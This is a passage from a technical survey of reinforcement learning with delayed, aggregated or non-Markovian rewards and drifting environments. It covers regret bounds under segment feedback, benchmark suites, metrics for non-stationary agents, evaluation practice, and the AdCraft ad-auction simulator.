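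Moving rewards in this way doesn't have to change the task. *RUDDER* constructs redistributed tasks that have the same optimal policies as the original. The method in *Beyond Temporal Proximity* moves rewards to the events that explain them and keeps the total the same.

### When the total is not a sum

All of this assumes that the total is a sum of per-step rewards, each depending only on the state and action at that step. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) gives a simple counterexample in which a robot earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. If the state records only current requests and deliveries, the same delivery sometimes earns a reward and sometimes doesn't, so no fixed value of r̂ is right. Gaon and Brafman propose algorithms that learn a small automaton to track the relevant history,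 and prove that some of them converge to an optimal policy.

The can-collecting robot would have the same problem if the office reported the largest single haul of the shift instead of the total. If two searches each had a haul of 3, the second would add nothing to the reported reward, but a model that fits a sum would credit both. The values it learns depend on how many searches a typical shift in its data contains, so they become wrong when the policy searches more or less often. The best action also depends on earlier hauls, which the battery gauge doesn't show. After a very good haul, there is little point in risking another search. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* (2021) makes the general point that policies that look only at the current state may do badly under such rewards, and it treats the sum as a special case.

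Feedback from people often has this form. In the mobile-health example in *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning with Bagged Decision Times* (Gao, Lai and colleagues, 2025), a phone suggests several activities in a day, and together the suggestions affect how committed the user is to being active that day. A third suggestion might help after two good ones or annoy the user after two bad ones. Because actions can interact like this, *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards* (Tang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the hidden rewards add up.

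### How often the simulator should report

A simulator can also give feedback on parts of an episode. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) worked out how much an agent benefits from more frequent feedback. Their model divides an episode of H steps into m segments of equal length, and the agent gets feedback once at the end of each segment. When m = H, this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and when m = 1, the agent gets feedback once per episode. The agent always sees its states and actions.

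The study compares two kinds of feedback. Under sum feedback, the agent receives the sum of the noisy rewards in the segment. Under binary feedback, it receives a 1 or a 0, like a thumbs up or down. The probability of a 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the expected reward for the segment's states and actions. This function is steep near x = 0 and almost flat when x is large. The study measures regret, the total shortfall against the best policy over K episodes.

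With binary feedback, using more segments helps a lot. The bound on their algorithm's regret contains the factor exp(H·r_max/2m), where r_max is the largest reward a step can give. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid an exponential factor of almost this size. In the robot example, the shift with a return of 6 gives a 0 about once in 400 times, and the better shift, with a return of 9, about once in 8,000 times, so the agent would need hundreds of shifts to tell them apart. With a separate bit for each half of the shift, the halves that differ have totals of 1 and 4 and give a 0 in 27% and 2% of cases, so a few dozen shifts are enough.

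With sum feedback, the number of segments, m, hardly affects regret. For S states and A actions, the regret of Du and colleagues' algorithm grows as SA√(HK), and no algorithm can do better than √(SAHK). Apart from logarithmic factors, neither bound depends on m. More segments mean more reports, but each report covers fewer steps and so gives less information about the value of the whole episode, which cancels the gain.

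Du and colleagues tested both results on small tasks with episodes of 100 steps, a maximum reward of 0.5 and 1 to 100 segments. They ran each setting 20 times.

- In the binary test, with nine states and 30,000 episodes, regret grew explosively as the number of segments fell from 20 to 1. The theoretical factor is about 1.3 with 100 segments, 3.5 with 20 and 70 billion with one. Actual regret can't grow that much, because an episode can lose at most 100 points. With one bit per episode, the guarantee is simply empty.
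- In the sum test, with three states and 1,000 episodes, regret stayed almost the same for small m and fell slightly for large m.

The sum result holds for algorithms that fit per-step rewards to the totals, but not for an agent such as PPO that treats each total as the reward for its latest action. Du and colleagues describe their algorithm of the first kind as computationally inefficient. The result also assumes fixed rules, so it doesn't apply directly to a simulator with drift.

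A table with one entry for every state and action is not practical for large tasks. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, therefore describe each state and action by d known features and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, so the agent has to learn only d weights, however many states there are. As before, the exponential factor remains under binary feedback, and the best possible regret under sum feedback does not depend on m, growing as d√(HK). They also let the algorithm choose where to divide each episode under binary feedback. Equal segments gave the best guarantee, though a clever choice of segments might still help in practice.

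Their review of related work includes a much harsher setting, which Zhuo and colleagues studied in 2026. Agents see only the total for each episode, not the states and actions that led to it, and in the worst case their regret must grow exponentially with episode length. Aggregation is therefore far less damaging when agents can still see the states and actions.

### Varying one difficulty at a time

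These proofs concern purpose-built algorithms. To find out how ordinary agents react to each difficulty, researchers have built suites that let users adjust each one separately. In Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues' *MDP Playground* (2019), the basic environment is a randomly generated task with eight states and eight actions. Users can set the reward delay, the noise in transitions and rewards, the number of irrelevant features and several other properties, all of which are off by default.

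Two of the settings control sparsity. The sequence length n is the number of states the agent has to pass through, in a particular order, to earn a reward. The reward density is the share of possible sequences that earn one. The experiments use six non-terminal states and two terminal ones, so there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible sequences of three different states. A density of 0.25 means that 30 of them earn a reward. If rewards are also delayed by d steps, the agent needs its last n + d observations and actions to act optimally.

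The main advantage of such small tasks is speed. A DQN run of 20,000 steps took about 35 seconds on one laptop core, so an experiment with five delays and ten random seeds took half an hour, while a single DQN run on an Atari game took four days of processor time. The suite can also add delays to Atari games. When Rajan and colleagues did this with Q*bert, the agent's performance fell as it had in the small tasks, though the results were noisier.

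Rajan and colleagues also found faults in the agents by running them on the small tasks. The score of one DQN implementation rose in proportion to the reward density, while the scores of the library's other agents did not. They traced this to the agent's rate of random exploration, which stayed constant while the other agents reduced theirs over time. They also found a broken component in another library's version of Rainbow, an improved DQN, and then saw the same fault on larger tasks. The suite has no setting for drift, and they list tasks that change over time as outside its scope.

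The suite that Mankowitz and Dulac-Arnold introduced can delay actions, observations or rewards, and can make sensors stick or drop out with a chosen probability and for a chosen time. It can also change the body of the simulated robot between episodes, for example the length of the pole in a cart-pole task. These changes are either random or cyclic. In a cycle, the value rises to a limit and then resets, like a machine that wears out until someone repairs it. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) reports the suite's main experiments.

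The tests used two strong agents of the time: D4PG, a descendant of DDPG, and DMPO, which improves a policy by giving more weight to actions with higher estimated values. Both performed better with late rewards than with late observations or actions, except on the humanoid, the hardest robot to keep upright. A late reward still reaches the agent eventually, and the robot can keep its balance in the meantime, whereas an agent with late observations reacts to a position the robot has already left. Adding sensor channels of pure noise slowed learning a little but hardly changed the final score.

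Combining the difficulties produces the most striking results. The easy level delays actions and observations by 3 steps each and rewards by 10, makes sensors stick or drop out for one step with a probability of 1%, and adds mild noise, slight changes in the robot's body and ten meaningless observations. Each of these left the agents close to their best scores on its own. The hard level delays actions and observations by 9 steps each and rewards by 40, and its sensor faults last 10 steps and have a probability of 10%. The table shows the average returns for D4PG and DMPO.

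| Level | Agent | Cart-pole | Walker | Quadruped | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | D4PG | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| None | DMPO | 859 | 978 | 998 | 788 |
| Easy | D4PG | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| Easy | DMPO | 464 | 474 | 568 | 1 |
| Medium | D4PG | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1 |
| Medium | DMPO | 156 | 65 | 180 | 1 |
| Hard | D4PG | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1 |
| Hard | DMPO | 138 | 63 | 145 | 1 |

At the easy level, the agent acts on an observation that is 3 steps old and its action takes effect 3 steps later, so it is always 6 steps behind. At the hard level it is 18 steps behind. The table can't show which combinations of difficulties lower the scores most, because the experiment turns them all on together. It also has no score for the best possible policy at each level, so part of the fall at the hard level may be unavoidable. The designers also chose agents with no special way to handle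 these difficulties. The scores are a useful record of how standard agents failed in 2020, and later benchmarks have looked more closely at what memory could recover.

### Whether memory can help

An agent with late or faulty observations should benefit from remembering past observations and actions. But a higher score for an agent with memory doesn't prove that memory helped, because the agents usually differ in other ways too. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* introduces the POBAX library, which addresses this problem by testing the task first. Researchers train two agents that are as similar as possible, one with the normal observations and one with more information about the state. If the better-informed agent scores higher, the task is memory-improvable, meaning that memory might close the gap. If it doesn't, something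 other than missing information is limiting the agents' scores.

In the game Battleship, for example, a fair upper target is the score of an agent with "perfect memory", which sees a grid of all its past hits and misses. The normal observation shows only whether the last shot hit. An agent with the full state is an unfair target because it also sees the ships, and no amount of remembering will reveal a ship that has not been hit.

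Many of the masked tasks that researchers use for this purpose fail the test. In these tasks, the designer hides either the positions or the velocities of a simulated walking robot. If the velocities are missing, the agent can work them out from a few successive positions, so the task needs little memory. On the position-only versions of two robots, Ant and Walker, a recurrent agent with masked readings even beat a memoryless agent that had all of them, so the type of network mattered more than the missing information. A researcher who saw only the recurrent agent's high score could easily mistake it for evidence of good memory. POBAX keeps two masked tasks that passed, Walker and HalfCheetah with only velocities visible, where the agent has to add up its movements over time to know its position.

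Training settings can also blur the comparison. In a maze task, running 256 parallel copies of the environment generally gave better results than running 64 for the same total number of steps. POBAX fixes such settings for each task. Its other tasks include mazes with a narrow view, a version of Battleship on a 10 × 10 grid and a survival game with the inventory hidden. Three agents with memory, one using a Transformer and two using recurrent networks, all scored between the memoryless agent and the better-informed one over 30 random seeds. POBAX leaves out one maze because all three agents failed on it, owing to its rare rewards and difficult exploration. Sparse rewards can make the memory test useless, since two agents that never find the goal score the same whatever they can see.

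### Late effects instead of late reports

In all of the delays so far, an action takes effect as usual and the simulator holds something back, but in many real tasks the effect itself is slow. *NutriRL* (Khan, Palika and Chakravarthy, 2026) simulates eating. The agent accepts or refuses one food at each of 50 half-hour steps, aiming for a hidden target of carbohydrates, fats and proteins. The body absorbs each meal gradually, following a bell-shaped curve that peaks some hours later. The agent sees what the body has already absorbed but not what it is still digesting, and it cannot undo what it has eaten.

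The agent receives a reward at every step, without delay. The reward rises as the body gets closer to the target and falls if the total overshoots it. An agent that eats and sees no change is therefore likely to eat again, and its reward falls only when all the meals take effect together.

Khan and colleagues compared a version without delay with six delayed versions, which combined a short (4 to 7 steps), medium (6 to 12) or long (10 to 20) average delay with a narrow or wide spread around the peak. They trained four agents for 5,000 episodes with five random seeds each. Without delay, all four learned to accept about three to five foods. With delay, PPO and a similar method based on Monte Carlo estimates gradually got worse and ate more than they needed, while DDQN became unstable. The spread made little difference compared with the length of the delay.

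SAC, an off-policy method that rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied, failed even with the shortest delay. It accepted about 25 foods per episode and overshot the target almost every time. It probably learned almost nothing, because its choices stayed highly random throughout training and a coin flip at each of the 50 steps would also give about 25 foods. Khan and colleagues describe the result as persistent overeating. They limit their conclusions to the configurations they tested, and a different setting for randomness might have changed this result.

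They also gave PPO a recurrent network, which can keep track of recent meals. This made no difference without delay, but with medium and long delays the agent got higher returns and overshot less often. It still did worse than agents without delay. Part of that loss is unavoidable, because food that takes ten hours to absorb can't bring the body to its target in the first hour. They didn't run the comparison that POBAX recommends, with an agent that can see the food still being digested. That agent's score would show how much of the remaining loss better memory could recover.

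## How agents are scored and compared

Researchers usually score an agent by its average return, which hides most of what happens when the environment changes. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, point out that one agent can score well by doing well before a change and failing after it, while another recovers from every change but does less well in between. Suppose a run has 100 episodes, the environment changes after episode 60, and the best possible score is 100 in every episode. The three agents below all average 60.

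| Agent | Episodes 1–60 | Episodes 61–70 | Episodes 71–100 | Average over the run | Average after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brittle | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Steady | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Recovering | 80 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 30 |

Recovery time is the number of steps or episodes an agent needs after a change to return to a stated level, and here it depends heavily on that level. If the target is the agent's own earlier score, the steady agent recovers at once, because its score never fell, and the other two never recover. If the target is 40% of the best possible score, the recovering agent takes ten episodes, but if it is 90%, none of the three agents reaches it.

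### Measuring the loss from a change

Dynamic regret adds up an agent's shortfall against the best policy for each episode:

D = (V*₁ − V₁) + (V*₂ − V₂) + … + (V*_K − V_K)

Here V*_k is the expected return of the best policy under the rules of episode k, and V_k is the expected return of the agent's policy. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, measures both from the starting state the agent faced. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar sum and notes that minimising it is analogous to maximising total reward.

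All three agents in the example have a dynamic regret of 4,000, so this measure doesn't distinguish them either. When agents face the same changes from the same starting states, dynamic regret ranks them exactly as total return does. Unlike total return, though, it shows how far an agent fell short of the best possible score, and a regret of 0 means it did as well as possible. If the best possible score had fallen to 40 after episode 60, an agent that scored 100 and then 40 would have a regret of 0, although its average return would have dropped sharply. The three agents do differ in their regret after the change, which is 4,000 for the brittle agent, 1,600 for the steady one and 2,800 for the recovering one.

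Dynamic regret needs an oracle, a reference policy that knows the simulator's hidden parameters and acts best at each moment. Researchers can compute one for a small task, but for a large task they often have to substitute a well-trained agent, and a weaker substitute makes the regret look smaller. Periods without change also lower regret per episode. If the brittle agent had another 900 perfect episodes before the change, its regret would still be 4,000, but its regret per episode would fall from 40 to 4.

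Run and Ding's formula for the area under the curve after a change needs no oracle. It adds up the returns J from the change at τ over the next K episodes:

AUC = J_τ + J_{τ+1} + … + J_{τ+K−1}

To compute the area, the experimenter has to know when the change happened and choose K. With K = 40, the recovering agent scores 1,200 and the brittle one 0, but with K = 10 both score 0. A researcher who chooses K after seeing the curves can therefore decide whether a slow learner looks better than a failed one. The area also doesn't include any performance an agent gave up before the change. Under gradual drift there is no single change point, so neither the area nor recovery time has a natural definition.

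Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, avoid the need for change times by training each agent a second time in a version of the task that never changes. Their drop ratio compares the areas under the two learning curves:

Drop = 1 − AUC(changing) / AUC(unchanging)

If each agent in the example would have kept its early score had the task not changed, the drops are 0.40 for the brittle agent, 0 for the steady one and 0.25 for the recovering one. An agent with a low early score gets a good ratio even though it performs poorly, because its score has little room to fall. For example, a policy that acts at random may have a drop near zero.

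An agent with a smaller drop can still do worse in the drifting task. One paper tested four algorithms, including SAC and a related method, SQL, with and without AES, which makes the agent's choices more random when its prediction errors grow. On simulated walking robots under steady drift, SQL with AES had a drop of 0.02 and SAC with AES had 0.24. But SAC with AES did better in the drifting task, with an area of 0.94 against 0.79, on a scale where plain SAC in the unchanging task scores 1.

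Scores on an unchanging task can also give the wrong ranking for changing ones. In a simple two-dimensional task with several goals, SAC scored highest of the four unmodified algorithms when nothing changed, with 1.00 against 0.89 or 0.90 for the others. Under abrupt changes it scored lowest, with 0.72 against 0.75 to 0.79. The published scores have no error margins, so SAC's last place is uncertain, but it clearly no longer led.

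For recovery time, Wang and colleagues add up the time between each change and the first return to the earlier level, then divide by the length of training, T:

Rec = [(recovery₁ − change₁) + (recovery₂ − change₂) + …] / T

By this measure, adding AES to SAC cut its average recovery time over 12 tasks from 13.96% to 7.74% of training. SAC with AES also scored higher than plain SAC in the unchanging tasks, so it probably had to regain a higher score to count as recovered, which makes the improvement more convincing.

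The formula has three weaknesses, however. It sums over the changes instead of averaging them, so a run with four changes gets roughly twice the figure of a run with two. A single lucky episode can count as recovery unless the experimenter smooths the curve or requires the agent to hold the level for a while. And if the change makes the task harder, as a heavier pole does in CartPole, even a perfect agent may never get back to its earlier score. Run and Ding avoid this problem by setting the target close to the oracle's return, but this again requires an oracle. Under either definition, leaving out runs that never recover makes the reported recovery time too short.

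Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, object to the oracle itself. A real environment never returns to an earlier state, they argue, so an agent should be judged in the situations it actually reached. Their deviation regret asks how much the agent would have gained, from each of those situations, by altering its policy in some fixed way φ:

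ρ(φ) = average over t of [G_t(φ) − G_t]

G_t is the agent's expected discounted reward over the next H steps, and G_t(φ) is the same quantity when the alteration φ is applied to the agent's policy. For the can-collecting robot, φ might be "always recharge on a low battery". The measure doesn't require an oracle or knowledge of when the environment changes, but the agent's actions must be random enough to estimate the reward the altered policy would have received.

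Bowling and Elelimy acknowledge that deviation regret can't rank agents, because each agent has its own history. A robot that has locked itself in a cupboard has no regret from then on, since no policy could earn any reward there. They accept that leaderboards may still have to use expected return. Their objection to oracles is weaker in a simulator, where the experimenter can rerun the same sequence of changes from the start.

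### When old conditions return

To test memory, Run and Ding recommend a run in which the environment starts under one set of rules, switches to another and then switches back. Re-adaptation latency is the recovery time after the second switch. Measuring it requires the same information as recovery time, plus a schedule that returns to earlier rules. A policy that never adapts gets a perfect score because it is still following the original rules when they return, so the score means little without the agent's results under the second set of rules. Run and Ding also note the opposite failure, in which an agent that forgets quickly does well after the first switch and badly after the second.

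Other metrics assume a sequence of N separate tasks. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, write p(i, j) for the agent's score on task j, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, after it has trained on tasks 1 to i. The forgetting of task i is the score lost between the end of its own training and the end of the sequence:

FG_i = max(p(i, i) − p(N, i), 0)

The benchmark reports the average forgetting score over all tasks but the last. Computing it requires knowing the boundaries between tasks and being able to pause training to test the agent on old ones. An agent that never learns a task has nothing to forget, so it scores a perfect 0. Agents that do learn can also have the same forgetting score but perform very differently. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) tested PPO and a safety-constrained variant on a simulated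 running robot that suffers damage. Both had a forgetting score of 0.242, but PPO's final reward averaged 2,079, compared with 1,488 for the variant.

Backward transfer uses the same scores without the floor at zero, so it also records old tasks that improve through later training:

BWT = average over i < N of [p(N, i) − p(i, i)]

Forward transfer measures whether earlier tasks speed up learning on a new one. It compares the area under the learning curve on task i with the area for an agent that trains on that task alone:

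FT_i = (AUC_i − AUC_i^alone) / (1 − AUC_i^alone)

Measuring forward transfer takes an extra training run for every task, because the continual agent is compared with a solo agent trained only on that task. A badly tuned solo agent makes transfer look better than it is. The formula also exaggerates differences on easy tasks, because it divides the gap between the two agents' areas under the training curve by one minus the solo agent's area. If the solo agent has an area of 0.95 and the continual agent 0.90, forward transfer is −1. With areas of 0.50 and 0.45, the gap is the same but forward transfer is only −0.1. Pan and colleagues compare seven benchmarks, and two of them report only average performance, which doesn't measure forgetting or transfer.

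### Scoring change detection

Some agents raise an alarm when they infer that the rules have changed. Three numbers describe how well they do this:

- Precision is the share of alarms that match a real change.
- Recall is the share of real changes that the agent detects.
- Delay is the average time between a change and its alarm.

If a run has ten changes and an agent raises 20 alarms, eight of them correct, its precision is 0.4 and its recall is 0.8. The experimenter has to know when the changes happen and decide how late an alarm can be and still count. An agent can get a recall of 1 and a delay of 0 by raising an alarm at every step, or a precision of 1 by reacting only to the most obvious jump. Delay covers only detected changes, so missing the hard ones shortens it. These scores don't apply to agents that adjust continuously without raising alarms, such as SAC with AES.

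*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) points out that part of an environment can change without altering anything the current policy experiences. No detector can find such a change while the agent keeps to that policy. If the can-collecting robot always recharges when its battery is low, it never finds out that a newly installed battery would make searching more rewarding. It would have to search occasionally, so poor recall may reflect too little exploration rather than a bad detector.

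### Dividing by the oracle's score

Scores from different periods or tasks come on different scales, which can be corrected by dividing the agent's return by the oracle's. An agent that earns 60 when the best possible is 100 gets 0.6. However, the ratio becomes unstable when the oracle's return is near zero and misleading when it is negative. Suppose an agent earns 90 out of 100 in each of ten episodes, then loses 5 in an episode where the oracle earns only 0.5. The last ratio is −10, so the average ratio is about −0.09, although the agent earned 89% of what was available over the whole run. If the oracle loses 10 and the agent loses 20, the ratio is 2, which wrongly suggests that the agent did twice as well as the oracle.

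Dividing the agent's total by the oracle's total avoids most of this, at the price of letting the richest periods dominate. Another common method sets a random policy at 0 and an expert at 1:

score = (R − R_random) / (R_expert − R_random)

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for agents that learn from fixed datasets. The formula fails in the same way when the expert does hardly better than chance, and the paper leaves datasets with near-zero rewards out of its analysis. The designer of a changing environment can't always drop periods with near-zero rewards, because adaptation may matter most then. AdCraft has two profit metrics that normalise by the best achievable profit.

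### Seeds and summaries

A seed fixes the random numbers of a run, and two runs of the same agent with different seeds can end far apart. The standard formula for the number of seeds per agent needed to detect a true difference Δ, when scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, is

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

*What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates how many seeds are needed for a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of finding a real difference. For runs with σ = 0.05, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes 99, which almost nobody runs.

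*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measured how uncertain results are with the usual handful of seeds. Its 95% confidence intervals, averaged over tasks, were about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Three seeds were too few to rank the methods. With ten seeds, the intervals were about ±5% on the easiest tasks and ±30% on the hardest. Small simulators make it practical to run far more seeds, and *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used at least 1,000 for its main sweeps.

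Comparisons also depend on how scores are summarized. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. They found that the median score, the usual summary, needs 50 to 100 runs to settle. Some papers had also reported the highest score reached at any point instead of the score at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored an older algorithm, DER, the same way the paper on the newer CURL had scored CURL, DER came out far ahead of CURL's published result. The highest score is even more misleading in a changing environment. It would be 100 for the brittle agent, 80 for the recovering one and 60 for the steady one, even though the steady agent scores higher than the brittle one after the change.

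Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarter of scores and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to outliers than the mean and needs fewer runs than the median, but it can hide failures in changing environments. If 5 of 20 runs collapse to 0 after a change and the other 15 score 80, the interquartile mean is 80, while the ordinary mean is 60. They also recommend the performance profile, which plots the share of runs above each score and would show that a quarter of the runs had failed.

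### Tuning on the whole run or its beginning

A hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts 16 for DQN and 25 for its successor, Rainbow. Researchers try many combinations and keep the one that scores best, which favours combinations that had lucky runs. If 200 settings were equally good and each got one run, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, the winner would appear about 0.14 better than it really was. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore recommends choosing the setting first and then evaluating it with new runs. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* uses different random seeds for tuning and evaluation for this reason.

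In lifetime tuning, researchers test each setting over the agent's entire run and report the best one on a run of the same length. In a changing environment, the chosen settings therefore suit changes that a deployed agent would not have met yet, and using new seeds doesn't solve this problem. *Position* (Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues, 2025) compared lifetime tuning with tuning on a fraction of the run, using DQN and SAC in several never-ending or changing environments. Under lifetime tuning, all the algorithms did equally well, so the results didn't show which ones suited continual learning. Under limited tuning, algorithms designed for continual learning beat the standard ones.

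In *Position* (2024), the earlier version of the paper, researchers tune an agent on the first k percent of its run, fix the settings and then run it for its whole lifetime. DQN agents tuned on 1% of a changing ball-catching game, or 20% of a grid world whose rewards swap, learned quickly at first and then got worse. Short tuning tended to select settings that work well early, with larger learning rates and less exploration. In the grid world, the selected learning rate was 0.001 instead of the default 0.0001.

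If the three agents at the start of this section were three settings of one algorithm, tuning on any part of the first 60 episodes would select the brittle one, and tuning on the whole run would give a three-way tie. The tuning period should therefore include at least one change, if an agent in real use could also be tuned on one. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* does this, tuning its continual-learning methods on only the original conditions and the first new task.

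However, limited tuning doesn't by itself produce a stable ranking. The 2024 version of *Position* also tested remedies for the decline. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, did consistently well in a never-ending pole-balancing task but was the worst remedy in the grid world. In the ball-catching game, it failed when the researchers chose settings by total or final score, but worked fairly well when they chose by the worst seed's score. Each comparison used ten seeds.

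### How rankings change

Omi and colleagues have the largest body of evidence on how evaluation choices alter rankings. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets. After they tuned every algorithm, IQL overtook BCQ on the 49 datasets shared with the original implementations. Results varied more across hyperparameter settings than across seeds for 92% of algorithm-dataset combinations. On robot-control tasks, the best score settled after 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle.

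The choice of tasks also affected which algorithm ranked first. Omi and colleagues drew thousands of random subsets from their 57 robot-control datasets. Among subsets of 10 to 15 datasets, a typical size for a published benchmark, 21% to 25% had a different winner from the full collection. Among subsets of 25, about 10% did. By searching through the subsets, they could put any of three algorithms in first place.

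These agents learned from recorded data in unchanging tasks, so the percentages don't apply directly to changing ones. In a changing environment, the researcher also chooses the kind, size and timing of the change, which probably leaves more room to select favourable conditions. Two smaller studies of continual learning also suggest that experimental choices can affect comparisons. *The Cell Must Go On* (2025) tuned agents on mini-games based on the online game Agar.io. SAC sometimes did better with settings tuned for a different mini-game than with those tuned for the one it was playing, which suggests that three seeds per setting were too few to find the best one. *Same Methods, Different Rankings* (2026) found that the ranking of five methods for learning a sequence of image-classification tasks depended on how much of the network was trainable.

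### What agents are told, and which controls to run

Two agents are comparable only if they get the same information. Run and Ding ask researchers to state which parts of the environment can change, whether the agent met changes in training, whether it is told when they happen, and whether its memory carries over from one set of rules to the next. An agent that is given the change times can clear its replay buffer at the right moment without having to detect the change. If the simulator returns the agent to a starting state at every change, the agent can infer from the reset that a change has happened. The reset also puts a robot that the change has knocked over back in its starting position. Wang and colleagues give every method the same schedule by placing the changes at the same fractions of training.

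Four controls show where an agent's losses come from:

| Control | What its score shows |
|---|---|
| The same agent in a stationary twin of the task | How much of the shortfall comes from ordinary slow learning and not from the change |
| A policy that stops learning before the change | Whether the change matters, and whether adapting gained anything |
| A learner that starts from scratch at each change | Whether old knowledge helps or gets in the way |
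| An oracle | How much any agent could have earned |

Suppose that after a change the oracle scores 100, the frozen policy 30, the restarted learner 50 and the agent under test 45. The agent has adapted, since it beats the frozen policy by 15, but it would have done better to discard what it had learned and start again. If the frozen policy had scored 95, the task would hardly have needed adaptation. Bowling and Elelimy warn that continual learning algorithms can't be expected to stand out in environments that don't require continual learning.

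The restarted learner is given the change times, so it has an advantage over an agent that must detect them. Run and Ding suggest a similar baseline for agents that adapt through their memory, in which the experimenter deletes everything recorded before the change. If the deletion improves an agent's performance a lot, its main problem is detecting the change. If it helps little, poor performance after the change is more likely due to slow learning or a harder task, and the stationary twin and the oracle can help tell these apart.

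## AdCraft: drift and aggregated reports in one simulator

AdCraft (Gomrokchi, Levin and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark simulator for agents that manage search advertising campaigns, in which a business pays to have its ad appear beside the results for chosen search terms, called keywords. In a live campaign, one report can cover thousands of auctions and may arrive late, so a bid that is too high can keep losing money until someone reads it. *Advancing Ad Auction Realism* (Chen, Nabi and Siniscalchi) likewise describes advertisers who get partial, aggregated feedback and don't know how many rivals they face or who those rivals are. AdCraft reproduces the aggregated reports and the hidden rivals but not the delay, because each report arrives before the agent has to bid again.

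### One simulated day

Each morning the agent sets a budget for the day and a bid of at least one cent for each keyword. AdCraft then does the following for each keyword:

1. It draws the number of auctions from a normal distribution and rounds it to a whole number.
2. It draws a rival bid for each auction. If the agent's bid is at least as high, the agent wins and its ad appears, which counts as an impression.
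3. It decides at random whether the user clicks, with a probability called the click-through rate. If so, the agent pays the rival's bid, not its own, as in a second-price auction.
4. It decides whether the click leads to a sale, called a conversion, with a probability called the conversion rate, and draws the revenue from that sale.

AdCraft draws rival bids from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at its centre. It can also replace the auction with formulas that calculate the chance of winning and the price directly from a bid, but the published experiments don't use them.

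Gomrokchi and colleagues work through a two-day example with two keywords. On the first day, the agent bids $0.75 on each and sets a budget of $10.

| | Keyword 1 | Keyword 2 | Reported to the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auctions | 15 | 12 | No |
| Impressions | 12 | 3 | Yes |
| Clicks | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| Price of each click | $0.42 to $0.74 | – | No |
| Total cost | $5.88 | $0 | Yes |
| Sales | 4 | 0 | Yes |
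| Revenue from each sale | $1.25 to $1.87 | – | No |
| Total revenue | $5.94 | $0 | Yes |

The profit is 6 cents. The agent can work out that a click on the first keyword both brought in and cost about 59 cents on average, but the individual prices would have been far more useful. Four of the ten clicks cost less than 59 cents each, 50 cents on average, and together made a profit of about 37 cents. The other six lost about 31 cents. An agent that knew this would lower its bid. But the agent sees only the total cost, which is also consistent with ten clicks at 59 cents each, and in that case a lower bid would win no clicks.

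The number of auctions is also hidden. Three impressions on the second keyword could mean that only three people searched for it, or that hundreds did and the agent lost nearly every auction.

On the second day, the example agent lowers its bid on the first keyword to $0.59 and leaves its bid on the second at $0.75 to collect more data. The first keyword gets two clicks for $0.92, and both lead to sales, bringing in $3.08. The second also gets two clicks and two sales, but the clicks cost $1.15 and the sales bring in $1.07. The day's profit is $2.08.

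Most of this was luck. A click on the first keyword is worth 62 cents on average, because half of the clicks lead to a sale and the average sale brings in $1.23. With the example's rival bids, a bid of 59 cents earns about 48 cents a day on average, not $2.16. A click on the second keyword is worth only 28 cents, while rival bids centre on 76 cents. A bid of 75 cents loses about 22 cents a day on average, and no bid can earn as much as one cent. Two days of reports contain hardly any evidence of these averages.

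The budget of $10 never ran out. AdCraft divides each day into 24 slices and updates the remaining budget after each one, so all the keywords share it. With a budget of $2 on the second day, the agent couldn't have afforded the last click, which cost 69 cents and brought in 55, and its profit would have been 14 cents higher. With a budget of $1, it would have missed profitable clicks too, and the day's profit would have fallen to $1.28.

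AdCraft's reward is the day's total profit across all keywords. With 100 keywords, the agent has to work out which of its 100 bids made or lost money, a credit assignment problem across keywords instead of across time. The observation includes totals for each keyword, but standard agents such as PPO use these totals to choose the next action, not as feedback on the last one.

In AdCraft, bids don't affect later auctions, so planning ahead brings almost no benefit. The one exception is an optional limit on losses, which ends the campaign early if cumulative profit falls too low. Other auction simulators make planning the main difficulty. In *DynamAuction* (2026), for example, past wins change the value of later opportunities.

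### The best bid

The expected profit from a bid b on one keyword is

E[profit(b)] = N × CTR × P(c ≤ b) × (v − E[c | c ≤ b])

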